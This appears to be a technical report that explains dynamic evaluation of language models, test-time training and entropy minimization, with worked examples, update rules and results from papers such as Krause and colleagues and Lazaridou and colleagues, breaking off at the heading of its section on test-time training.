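# Dynamic evaluation, test-time training and entropy minimization before large language models

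## What it means for a model to learn while it is being tested

Machine learning normally separates training from testing. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its predictions on example data, and those numbers then stay fixed during testing and use. From 2010 onwards, several groups of researchers built models that keep adjusting these numbers on the test data. Their work falls into three families. In dynamic evaluation, a language model, which assigns probabilities to text, scores a passage, takes a short training step on it and then scores the next one. Test-time training began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes. The classifier trains briefly on a side task whose labels come from the test image itself, such as predicting how far the image has been rotated. Entropy minimization pushes a classifier towards more confident predictions on the test data,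 without any outside correction.

### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. A loss function turns each prediction into a single number, small when the prediction is good. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and steepness in which the loss rises as that weight grows. A gradient step moves every weight a little the other way:

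$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and predicts $y$ as $wx$, and the loss is half the squared error. If $w = 1$ and the example is $x = 2$, $y = 4$, the model predicts 2 and the loss is 2. The gradient is $-(4-2) \times 2 = -4$, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4. The prediction becomes 2.8 and the loss falls to 0.72.

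Training repeats this step many times over many examples. Each step usually uses a mini-batch, a small group of examples. The average gradient over the mini-batch estimates the gradient over the whole training set, and the estimate improves as the batch grows (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015, *Batch Normalization*). A method that learns from one test image at a time therefore works with a rough estimate.

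The usual practice is to freeze a model's weights after training. This unadapted model is the baseline that every method of learning during testing has to beat. Papers on dynamic evaluation, such as *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019), call the ordinary procedure "static" evaluation. Freezing has the practical advantage that the same input always gets the same output. If the weights change during testing, the model's answer for an image can depend on which images came before it.

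A model with frozen weights can still react to what it has just read. A recurrent network, the standard language model of the 2010s, has a temporary memory called the hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the recent text and changes with every word. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017), Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues argue that such networks often fail to exploit new patterns that recur within a test text, and therefore update the weights during testing.

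### Distribution shift

The main reason to adapt a model is distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it meets in testing or use. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, write this as $p(x_t, y_t) \neq p(x_s, y_s)$, meaning that the joint probability of inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ differs between the test data (subscript $t$, for "target") and the training data (subscript $s$, for "source"). Most methods address covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the correct label for any given input stays the same, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred but still shows a dog. In label shift, each class looks the same but the classes occur in different proportions.

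Krause and colleagues, for example, trained a character-level language model on the Hutter Prize data, which is 100 million bytes of Wikipedia text with very little Spanish. They then ran the model on Spanish text from the European Parliament. After 10,000 characters, they had the model with fixed weights continue the text. It soon switched to English that resembled the Wikipedia data.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Other researchers later built a second test set of 2,000 images, CIFAR-10.1, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. People see no difference between the two sets and label both equally well. Yet in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an ordinary classifier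 with frozen weights got 8.9% of the original test images wrong and 17.4% of the new ones. Nobody could have trained for the shift in advance, because its nature was unknown. The paper starts from the observation that even an unlabeled test image gives a hint about the distribution it came from.

### Measuring surprise and measuring doubt

Perplexity and bits per character both measure how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better for both. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, so a perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 50 words. Bits per character is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the character that came next, so one bit corresponds to a probability of one half. The stronger of the two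 word-level models that Krause and colleagues tested on the Penn Treebank, a set of Wall Street Journal articles, had a perplexity of 57.7 before any adaptation. Their character-level model scored 1.24 bits per character on the Hutter Prize data, or a typical probability of about 42% for the correct character.

Both measures need to know what really came next. The entropy of a prediction does not. For a classifier that gives probability $p_c$ to each class $c$, it is

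$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

and it measures how evenly the prediction spreads over the classes. With two classes at 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the highest value possible for two classes. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322$, or about 0.47 bits. At 1 and 0 it is zero.

The factors 0.152 and 3.322 are the losses, in bits, that the model would incur if the first or the second class, respectively, were correct. Entropy is thus the loss the model would expect if its own probabilities were right. If the second class is correct, the actual loss is 3.32 bits, but the entropy is still 0.47 bits. Because entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct, a classifier can lower it without labels, but doing so can leave the classifier confident in a wrong answer.

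### Batch normalization

Many image classifiers contain a component called batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced to speed up training. It acts separately on each channel, that is, on each feature that a layer of the network computes. First it subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, so that the values centre on zero with a standard spread. Then it multiplies by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$:

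$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

The scale and shift are ordinary weights trained by gradient descent. The mean and standard deviation are statistics that the network computes from the current mini-batch during training. For testing, engineers replace them with fixed values estimated from the training set. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) points out that gradient descent neither uses nor updates these fixed values, although they affect every prediction the finished model makes.

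Under distribution shift, the fixed statistics no longer match the data. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training images, and fog raises its mean to 5. Normalizing with the old values then centres the channel on 3 instead of 0, and every later layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposes recomputing the mean and standard deviation on the batch of test images, which requires no loss or gradient step. However, this makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in its batch, which matters when test batches are small or unbalanced.

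### The corrupted-image benchmarks

Most evidence on adapting image classifiers comes from two test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by damaging existing images with software. CIFAR-10-C starts from the CIFAR-10 test images. ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes and over a million training images. Both use the same 15 corruption types in four groups:

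- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms on a cold lens. Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. The baseline in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), a 26-layer classifier with frozen weights, misclassified 40.8% of CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity.

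*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) still runs its experiments on both benchmarks, at severity 5 only, which for ImageNet-C means 750,000 images. Scores from different papers are not always directly comparable. Sun and colleagues give their main ImageNet-C results at severity 5, Wang and colleagues average over all five severities, and Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network.

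Researchers are not supposed to train on the corrupted images used for testing. Adapting models follow this rule until testing begins, then learn from those same images without labels. Comparing an adapting model with a more robust frozen one is therefore not quite like for like, since only the adapting model learns from the test set.

### Discarding the changes or keeping them

A model that changes its weights on a test input can either discard the changes before the next input or batch, which is called episodic adaptation, or keep them, which is called online adaptation. Sun and colleagues built both versions of their method. The standard version starts from the trained weights for each image and takes ten gradient steps, while the online version starts from the weights left by the previous image and takes only one.

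Online adaptation can collect information over thousands of inputs. If these are all images degraded by the same fog, each one helps the model a little with the next. Xiao and Snoek note that online methods typically assume that the whole stream comes from one distribution, and that when it does not, they risk error accumulation (wrong predictions serve as training targets and lead to more wrong predictions) and forgetting (loss of accuracy on the original training distribution). In the worst case the model collapses, meaning its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. Episodic adaptation avoids this build-up of errors because it discards each update after the input that caused it, but it also gains nothing from a long stream.

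### The three families compared

With these terms the methods fit into one table. It describes each family in its best-known form.

| Family | Where the training target comes from | Learning before or after the prediction | Which weights change | Whether changes persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic evaluation, as in Krause and colleagues | The text that actually followed | After: the model scores a segment, then learns from it | All weights | Yes, with a steady pull back towards the trained weights |
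| Test-time training, as in Sun and colleagues | A label made from the input, such as its angle of rotation | Before | The lower layers, which the main task and the side task share | No in the standard version, yes in the online version |
| Entropy minimization, as in Wang and colleagues | The model's own predicted probabilities | After by default, so the gradient step helps only the next batch | The scales and shifts of the normalization layers, under 1% of all weights; the layers also re-estimate their statistics on each batch | Yes by default |

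In language modelling, the text itself supplies the correct answer, since the next stretch shows what the model should have predicted. The model must be scored on each passage before training on it, because otherwise it would already have seen the answers. Krause and colleagues keep to this order, so they obtain a valid probability for the whole text. They also note that the approach does not carry over directly to general supervised tasks. An image classifier, for example, is not told the correct label after each prediction.

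Test-time training gets around the missing label by giving the model a side task, such as recognizing how an image has been rotated, for which the computer can generate the correct answer itself. Since there is no feedback to wait for, Sun and colleagues favor updating the model before it predicts, so that the update can help with the current image. The generated labels are always correct, but learning to recognize rotations helps the model recognize dogs only to the extent that both tasks push the shared layers in the same direction. The side task also has to be part of the original training.

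Entropy minimization needs no side task and no change to training. Wang and colleagues take the gradient step after the prediction so that one pass through the network serves both the prediction and the update. Of the three methods, entropy minimization has the least reliable target, because when a prediction is wrong, the update makes the model more confident in it.

### Fine-tuning and domain adaptation

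Fine-tuning is an older way to fit a trained model to new data. It continues training on labelled examples of the new kind, which someone has to collect and label, before the model goes into use. Of the methods in this report, dynamic evaluation is the closest to fine-tuning, because each update is an ordinary training step with the ordinary loss. But dynamic evaluation trains on the test text itself, and the model has to score each part of that text before learning from it.

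Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on the labelled training set together with unlabelled new data. In one such method, which Sun and colleagues use as a comparison, the model trains on the labelled training images and the entire unlabelled test set before making its predictions. This requires that the test data are known in advance and the training data are still available. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer may release a model without its training data, for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit.

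Source-free domain adaptation falls between these practices and learning during testing. It adapts the model without the training data but still processes the whole test set before making any predictions. Xiao and Snoek treat it as a separate practice. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, count it as one form of test-time adaptation, alongside the online and single-batch forms. The term more commonly refers only to updating an already trained model on unlabelled test data during testing, without changing how it was trained. Entropy minimization fits this narrower definition, but the method of Sun and colleagues, strictly speaking, does not.

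A single paper can include both the middle case and true online learning. Wang and colleagues adapt online on ImageNet-C, predicting as the images arrive. For their main CIFAR-10-C comparison they adapt offline, updating the model on the test images first and then repeating the predictions, to make the comparison with other offline methods fair.

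## Dynamic evaluation of language models

Before neural networks, the usual language model was the n-gram model, which predicts text from counts of how often each word followed the preceding one, two or three words in a training text. These counts never change, but a word that has just appeared is much more likely to appear again. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) gives the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers but 0.0037% of the words on Wikipedia as a whole. A model with fixed counts therefore underestimates the word's probability throughout that page. Speech researchers addressed this problem with simple methods more than twenty years before dynamic evaluation became a serious method.

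### From word caches to gradient steps

Kuhn's *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* (1988) proposed a model that gives higher probabilities to recently used words. This cache model keeps a list of recent words, estimates word frequencies from it and mixes them with the fixed model's predictions. For example, if the fixed model gives a word a probability of 0.01%, the word makes up 3% of the cache, and the cache counts for a tenth of the mixture, the word's probability rises to about 0.31%. In 1991 Jelinek and colleagues extended the cache to a trigram model, which also uses the two preceding words. According to Grave and colleagues, this lowered both perplexity and the speech recognizer's word error rate.

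A cache works alongside a language model without changing its weights. In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) instead continued training the model on the test text. Their recurrent network helped a speech recognizer choose among candidate transcriptions. They pointed out that with fixed weights, a person's name that recurs throughout the test text gets a very small probability every time. The hidden state changes too rapidly to hold such information for long, so they assumed that the weights should store it. Their network took a gradient step after every word, at a fixed learning rate of 0.1, and went through the test text only once.

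Because a neural network learns similar internal representations for related words, a gradient step on test text in which "dog" occurs often also raises the probability of "cat", which a list of words cannot do.

On Wall Street Journal material, the perplexity of a mixture of three such networks fell from 151 to 128. Speech recognition improved much less, with the word error rate falling from 11.6% to 11.3%. On a separate evaluation set, where the researchers combined the networks with a large n-gram model, continued training raised the error rate from 15.5% to 16.3%. Mikolov and colleagues thought this was probably because the sentences in that set were not consecutive, so what the network learned from one did not help with the next. Another problem in speech recognition is that the model trains on the recognizer's guesses about what someone said, and some of those guesses are wrong.

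In the slides for a talk of the same title, Mikolov (2010) also gave figures for the Penn Treebank. Continued training during testing lowered the perplexity of a mixture of eight networks only slightly, from 105.4 to 104.5. Mixing the fixed networks with the ones that kept training lowered it to 97.4. The two versions evidently made different errors, and the mixture always included networks whose weights the test text could not change.

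### Graves and the fairness of learning from a test

Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the name "dynamic evaluation", which he credited to Mikolov, and defended the practice. He considered it legitimate for the network to learn from the test data as long as it sees the data only once, because the inputs in text prediction are also the targets. He added that this makes for a fairer comparison with file compression programs, which have no separate training and test data and predict everything once. The comparison is close because a decompressor could repeat every weight update, since each update depends only on text it has already recovered.

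Graves worked with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks with memory cells that keep information for longer. On the Penn Treebank, dynamic evaluation lowered the perplexity of his word-level network from 138 to 126, and that of a version trained with random noise on its weights from 126 to 117. Mikolov's doctoral thesis had reported a much smaller gain for a simpler recurrent network, from 124.7 to 123.2. Graves took this as a sign that LSTMs adapt faster.

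The effect was larger on the Hutter Prize data. Graves trained a network of about 21 million weights on the first 96 million bytes and held out the last 4 million. The network needed 1.67 bits per character on the held-out part with fixed weights and 1.33 with dynamic evaluation. Ordinary compressors such as zip need more than 2, and the program that then held the Hutter Prize reached 1.28 on the full data, counting its own code. The score of 1.33 was better than the network's 1.42 on its training data. Graves attributed this to the network underfitting the training data and to the uneven difficulty of the text, since markup is easier to predict than prose.

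He attributed the gain to the long-range coherence of Wikipedia, where some words are far more frequent in one article than in another. Text generated by the network shows how recent training data can affect the weights. The last complete article in the training data was about intercontinental ballistic missiles, and the generated text is full of references to missiles. It also mentions the writer Italo Calvino and the International Organization for Standardization, two other recent topics.

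### The neural cache

Dynamic evaluation had a close rival by 2016. The neural cache of Grave and colleagues (Édouard Grave, a different researcher from Alex Graves) brought Kuhn's idea to neural networks without changing any weights. At every position the cache stores the network's hidden state $h_i$ together with the word $x_{i+1}$ that came next. To predict a new word, it compares the current hidden state $h_t$ with all the stored ones and favours the words that followed similar states:

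$$p_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \mathbb{1}[w = x_{i+1}] \, \exp(\omega \, h_t^{\top} h_i)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[w = x_{i+1}]$ equals 1 where the stored word is $w$ and 0 elsewhere. The product $h_t^{\top} h_i$ is large when the two contexts are similar, and $\omega$ controls how much this similarity affects a stored word's weight. At $\omega = 0$ every stored word has the same weight, and the formula reduces to a cache like Kuhn's. As with the older caches, the final prediction is a weighted average of this distribution and the network's own.

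On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with 2 million training words, a cache of 100 words lowered an LSTM's perplexity from 99.3 to 81.6, and a cache of 2,000 words lowered it to 68.9. When Grave and colleagues trained the same kind of network on WikiText-103, which has 103 million training words and the same test set, the largest improvement fell from about 30% to about 16%.

On LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels in which the model must predict the last word, their cache reduced perplexity on the development set from 4,088 to 138 but raised it from 94 to 129 on a control set of ordinary passages. More than 83% of the development passages contain the missing word earlier in the text, against 14% of the control passages. The cache relies on repetition, so one fixed mixing weight cannot suit both sets. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*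 (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) later extended the memory from a few thousand words to millions of stored states and reported significant gains on text from new distributions.

### The procedure, step by step

Krause and colleagues made dynamic evaluation the subject of their paper because, in their view, earlier papers had treated it as an aside. They start from the idea that a collection of texts has one global distribution $P_g$, made up of many local ones, one for each topic, author or article. Training finds the best single model of the whole collection, but at any point in the test only one local distribution applies, and the recent text gives evidence about which one it is.

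1. Copy the trained weights $\theta_g$ to a working set, $\theta_0$, and cut the test text into short segments $s_1, s_2, \dots$ For word-level models the segments are 5 words long and for character-level models 20 characters.
2. Compute the probability that the current weights $\theta_{i-1}$ give to the segment $s_i$. Its negative logarithm is the loss $L(s_i)$, which goes into the final score and does not change afterwards.
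3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. The calculation goes back only to the start of the segment, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text.
4. Take a training step, which produces the weights $\theta_i$.
5. Score the next segment with the new weights, and repeat.

Mikolov and colleagues used one-word segments. Longer segments give a more accurate gradient, and they save computation because the model updates its weights less often.

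### The update rule and its decay term

The simplest update in Krause and colleagues' paper adds one term to an ordinary gradient step:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla L(s_i) + \lambda (\theta_g - \theta_{i-1})$$

The middle term moves the weights towards values that would have predicted the last segment better. The last term pulls them a fraction $\lambda$ of the way back to the trained weights. Subtracting $\theta_g$ from both sides and applying the rule repeatedly shows how the two terms work together:

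$$\theta_i - \theta_g = -\eta \sum_{j=1}^{i} (1-\lambda)^{\,i-j} \, \nabla L(s_j)$$

The adapted parameters differ from the trained ones by a weighted sum of all past gradients, in which older gradients count less. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a gradient's weight falls below half after seven further segments. With $\lambda = 0$, every gradient keeps its full weight. Krause and colleagues chose the decay because they expected the local distribution to keep changing, so that recent text should count more. The decay also limits how far the parameters move from their trained values, and later methods for image classifiers use similar terms for that purpose.

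In an example with a single weight, the trained model gives a word a probability of 0.05. The weight is the word's log-odds, $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so its trained value is $\theta_g = -2.944$. When the word occurs, the loss is $-\ln p$ and its gradient is $-(1-p) = -0.95$. With $\eta = 1$, the weight moves to $-1.994$, which raises the probability to about 0.12. The decay term is zero in this step because the weight started at its trained value.

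The next word is a different one. The loss is now $-\ln(1-p)$, with gradient $p = 0.12$, which lowers the weight by 0.12. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the decay lowers it by a further $0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095$. The weight becomes $-2.209$ and the probability about 0.10. Without decay, the probability would have been about 0.11. Even here, most of the correction comes from the gradient, because the loss penalizes the probability given to a word that does not appear.

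The first step raises the word's probability from 0.05 to 0.12, which lowers the loss by about 1.26 bits if the word comes next and raises it by about 0.11 bits if it does not. The step therefore improves the expected score only when the word's true chance of coming next is above roughly 8%. This is often the case in text where words tend to cluster but rarely in a list of unrelated sentences, which fits Mikolov's result on the unordered evaluation set.

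### Scaling the steps

A network has millions of weights, and the usual size of the gradient differs greatly between them, so one learning rate cannot suit them all. RMSprop, a common training method, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. At the start of a test text there are almost no recent gradients to average. Krause and colleagues therefore measured the typical size in advance, on the training data. If $\nabla L_k$ is the gradient on the $k$-th of $N_b$ training batches, the mean square for each weight is

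$$MS_g = \frac{1}{N_b} \sum_{k=1}^{N_b} (\nabla L_k)^2$$

and the full rule becomes

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta \, \frac{\nabla L(s_i)}{\sqrt{MS_g} + \epsilon} + \lambda (\theta_g - \theta_{i-1}) \odot RMS_{\text{norm}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{MS_g}$ means that a gradient of typical size for a given weight moves that weight by about $\eta$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. $RMS_{\text{norm}}$ is $\sqrt{MS_g}$ divided by its average over all weights, and the elementwise product $\odot$ gives each weight its own decay rate. Weights with large typical gradients affect the network's behaviour more, so Krause and colleagues let them return to their trained values faster. They capped $RMS_{\text{norm}}$ at $1/\lambda$ so that no weight overshoots its trained value.

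### Why the score is still a probability

At step 2 the weights $\theta_{i-1}$ depend only on segments the model has already scored. For any given past, the same weights therefore give the probabilities of all possible next segments, which add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the segments in the text gives a proper probability for the whole text, as it would with fixed weights.

The one-weight example shows what would go wrong if the model updated on each word before scoring it. If the word occurred, the model would give it a probability of 0.12. If it did not occur, the update would lower its probability to about 0.048, and the model would give its absence a probability of 0.952. These two probabilities add up to 1.07 instead of 1, and the score would overstate how well the model predicts, because its weights would already be fitted to the correct answer.

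### What it gained on recurrent networks

Krause and colleagues first trained an ordinary LSTM with 20 million weights on the Penn Treebank, then added their changes one at a time. They tuned the settings on the validation set and measured perplexity on the test set.

| Method on the same LSTM | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 85.6 |
| Gradient step at every word, as in 2010 | 76.2 |
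| Gradient step every five words | 75.6 |
| The same, with decay towards the trained weights | 74.8 |
| Scaled steps, with plain decay | 72.2 |
| Scaled steps, with scaled decay | 71.7 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from the 2010 method. Of the additions, scaling the steps helped most, contributing 2.6 points. Plain decay contributed only 0.8 points, though it mattered a great deal in later work on models that learn from their own predictions.

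The second base model was the AWD-LSTM, a more heavily regularized network that was then among the best on these data. Krause and colleagues compared their gains with those other groups reported for the neural cache. The base models are separate reimplementations, and their starting scores differ slightly, so each entry shows perplexity before and after adaptation.

| Model and data | Neural cache | Dynamic evaluation |
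|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 82.3 to 72.1 (−12%) | 85.6 to 71.7 (−16%) |
| LSTM, WikiText-2 | 99.3 to 68.9 (−31%) | 103.4 to 59.8 (−42%) |
| AWD-LSTM, Penn Treebank | 57.3 to 52.8 (−8%) | 57.7 to 51.1 (−11%) |
| AWD-LSTM, WikiText-2 | 65.8 to 52.0 (−21%) | 66.1 to 44.3 (−33%) |

Dynamic evaluation performed better in all four cases, despite a slightly worse starting point each time. On WikiText-2, the plain LSTM with dynamic evaluation beat the AWD-LSTM with fixed weights. WikiText-2 keeps its articles in their original order, and Krause and colleagues took the larger gains on it as evidence that the method exploits regularities across neighbouring documents. The stronger base model gained less on both data sets.

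Krause and colleagues argue that gradient steps should outperform the cache because a cache changes only the output probabilities, not how the hidden state develops from one step to the next. It therefore captures little about how successive elements combine. This limitation matters most when individual elements carry little meaning, as in character-level models, where the letter "e" gives almost no information about the topic. Dynamic evaluation improved their character-level network, which had 46 million weights, from 1.24 to 1.08 bits per character on the Hutter Prize data. On text8, which is Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, a similar network improved from 1.27 to 1.19. The gain on text8 is only half as large, which suggests that part of the benefit on the Hutter Prize data came from repetitive markup or stretches of foreign text.

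They also tested a cheaper variant, sparse dynamic evaluation. It leaves all the original weights alone and inserts a new matrix $M$ that modifies the hidden state at every step:

$$h'_t = h_t + M h_t$$

The matrix $M$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the unadapted model. The gradient steps change only $M$. Krause and colleagues applied it to 500 of the network's 2,800 hidden units, which requires $500 \times 500 = 250{,}000$ adaptable numbers, about 0.5% of the usual count. This version reached 1.13 bits per character on the Hutter Prize data, keeping about two thirds of the full gain.

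### Spanish text and a model trained on English

In most of these tests the new text resembled the training text. Krause and colleagues tested a large shift by applying the network and settings they had used for the Hutter Prize data to Spanish parliamentary proceedings. They averaged the loss over 500 sequences from the first 5 million characters. For comparison, they split the Hutter Prize test set into 500 sequences of 10,000 characters each.

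On both texts, dynamic evaluation was clearly ahead of the fixed model after a few hundred characters. On Wikipedia, its advantage peaked after about 2,000 to 3,000 characters. On Spanish, the advantage was much larger and still growing at the end. This may be because an English Wikipedia article has only a few local patterns to learn, such as its topic and names, while Spanish differs from the training text in nearly everything, including spelling.

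After 10,000 characters of Spanish, the fixed model lapsed into English, while the adapted model wrote 300 characters resembling Spanish. Its output mixed real words such as "Señora" and "presente" with invented ones such as "frónmida" and "Adamirmidad", and made no sense. By then the network had taken about 500 gradient steps on Spanish, evidently enough to pick up spelling patterns, frequent words and a parliamentary flavour, but far too few to learn the language.

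The adapted model kept updating while it generated text. It produced each segment with fixed weights, then took a training step on that segment as if it were real text. Krause and colleagues expected these updates to make the regularities in generated text more consistent, because a pattern that occurs once becomes more likely to occur again. The updates also reinforce mistakes, such as made-up words, with no real text to correct them. The 300 generated characters involved only about 15 updates, too few to show whether errors would build up. The experiment also ended with the Spanish text, so it did not measure how much English the adapted model had lost.

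### Transformers

By 2019 the Transformer had overtaken recurrent networks. It uses attention, which lets each new prediction draw directly on the stored representations of earlier words rather than on a single running summary of the text. This is already a form of adaptation to recent text, so it was unclear whether gradient steps would still help. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models*, the same four researchers reasoned that dynamic evaluation should bring little or no benefit if Transformers adapt fully to the style of what they have just read.

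They tested this on pretrained Transformer-XL models, which keep the representations of earlier segments in memory so that attention can reach further back. The gradient steps used the same segments as the model, which were 128 characters long in the character-level tests, with a memory of 3,800 characters. They compared plain gradient steps with the scaled rule.

| Data | Fixed weights | Plain gradient steps | Scaled steps |
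|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter Prize data (bits per character) | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.940 |
| text8 (bits per character) | 1.085 | 1.042 | 1.038 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 18.1 | 17.0 | 16.4 |

Dynamic evaluation still helped Transformers, so attention was not picking up everything that the gradient steps could find. The improvement on the Hutter Prize data was 5%, compared with 13% for the recurrent network of 2017. The researchers wrote that the gains were "not nearly as large" as on weaker models, and concluded that Transformers are somewhat better on their own at using recurring patterns. The AWD-LSTM had already gained less than the plain LSTM, so the smaller gain probably reflects the strength of the base model as much as anything particular to Transformers.

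On WikiText-103, the researchers set the decay rate to zero after tuning, since pulling the weights back brought no noticeable gain on the validation data. They suspected that this model's output layer limited the method. To save computation with a vocabulary of 268,000 words, the layer represents rare words less richly, which may make it harder to adapt to rare words that have just appeared. They suggested combining dynamic evaluation with the neural cache, which keeps its own list of words. They also pointed out that their training and test texts came from the same source, and that Transformers might struggle more to adapt when the sources differ.

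### Test text newer than the training text

Test text is often newer than training text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse a language model does on text written after its training data, and whether dynamic evaluation can recover the loss. They trained a Transformer-XL with 287 million weights on documents up to September 2017 and tested it on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, a thousand for each month. A control model of the same design was trained on the same amount of text, including documents from the test period but none of the test documents. Comparing the two models month by month separates the effect of the text being newer from differences in difficulty between months.

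"Mind the Gap: Assessing Temporal Generalization in Neural Language Models" compared a model trained only on older text with one whose training data included the test period. The outdated model had higher perplexity on all three datasets, by 6% on the public WMT news archive, 16% on CustomNews, a much larger news collection, and 8% on arXiv abstracts. The gap widened as the test text got further from the training period. A model 60% larger had lower perplexity overall but became outdated at the same rate.

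For dynamic evaluation, they fed the outdated model the test documents in order of publication and trained it on each one after scoring it. They took several gradient steps per document, without pulling the weights back towards their original trained values. Krause and colleagues had used the method mainly to follow local changes within a text, but here the updates had to carry new information from one document to the next over two years.

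| Perplexity, 2018–2019 | WMT news | CustomNews | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, trained on recent text | 21.11 | 18.38 | 21.38 |
| Outdated, fixed weights | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
| Outdated, all weights updated | 22.17 | 20.72 | 20.98 |
| Outdated, only bias terms updated | 22.16 | 20.96 | 21.24 |
| Outdated, only word embeddings updated | 22.32 | 21.21 | 22.27 |

On the scientific abstracts, the updates more than closed the gap, and the outdated model overtook the control after about a week's worth of new documents. On both news collections, the updates closed only about a fifth of the gap, and the updated model kept falling further behind the control, though more slowly than before.

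Dynamic evaluation helped much more with new vocabulary than with the text as a whole. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words that were frequent in the test documents but rare or absent in the training text, such as "Ardern", the name of New Zealand's new prime minister, and "Novichok", a nerve agent. On these words the outdated model's perplexity was 110, five times its average. Dynamic evaluation cut it by 40%, to 66. The reduction for all words was just over 1%, because the new words are too rare to change the average much.

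A further breakdown separates the effect of the gradient steps from that of attention. When a new word appeared a second time in a document and its first occurrence was still in memory, the fixed model had a perplexity of 76, because attention could copy the word. When the first occurrence had dropped out of memory, perplexity was above 2,700. Dynamic evaluation reduced these figures to 44 and 1,430. It also reduced the perplexity of a word's first occurrence in a document from 695 to 357. Attention cannot copy a word that has not yet appeared in the document, so this gain must come mostly from weight updates on earlier documents.

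Updating only the 198,000 bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer, worked nearly as well as updating all 287 million parameters. Updating only the word embeddings, which represent individual words, helped less, although they have 52 million parameters. Adapting to new words therefore involved more than changing their embeddings.

The updates also made the model worse on older text, an effect Krause's experiments were not designed to show. Lazaridou and colleagues took the model that had been updated on documents from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on documents from the original training period, 2007 to 2017. It did worse on them than the model with fixed weights, and the gap was larger for older documents. They call this catastrophic forgetting, although they describe the rise in perplexity as gentle. Pulling the weights back towards their trained values during the updates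 might have limited the forgetting, but it would also have made the model retain less of the news.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether the updated model knew more facts. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models trained on text up to different years 438 questions about who held which government office in 2019, and the models with older training text answered fewer correctly. But they reported the benefits of dynamic evaluation only as perplexity.

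### Cost, separate weights and tuning

Scoring a text with fixed weights takes one forward pass through the network. Dynamic evaluation also computes gradients over the whole text and updates the weights for each segment. Krause and colleagues considered the extra computation for the updates themselves slight, but computing the gradients adds a substantial amount, and a system that serves many users would have to do it for each user.

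Memory is the harder constraint. Language models normally process many texts in parallel with one shared set of weights. Dynamic evaluation updates the weights differently for each text, so each text needs its own copy. For the 46-million-weight network, 32 parallel texts would take nearly 1.5 billion numbers. The sparse variant would need 8 million for its matrices, plus one copy of the original network. The bias-only updates of Lazaridou and colleagues would allow a similar saving. They did not need separate copies for their own stream, because all documents were supposed to contribute to one model.

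The method also depends on settings chosen before the test, such as the learning rate, decay rate and segment length. In these papers the researchers chose most of them on validation text that closely resembled the test text. The Spanish experiment is an encouraging exception, because its settings came from Wikipedia data and still worked. The best learning rates in *Mind the Gap* were $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for WMT news, $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for CustomNews and $10^{-3}$ for the scientific abstracts, a twentyfold range for models of identical design. Lazaridou and colleagues tuned each rate on three months of documents, then ran the model for two years. They left it to future work to find a rate that balances fast adaptation against stability when the coming text is unknown.

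## Test-time training with a self-supervised side task

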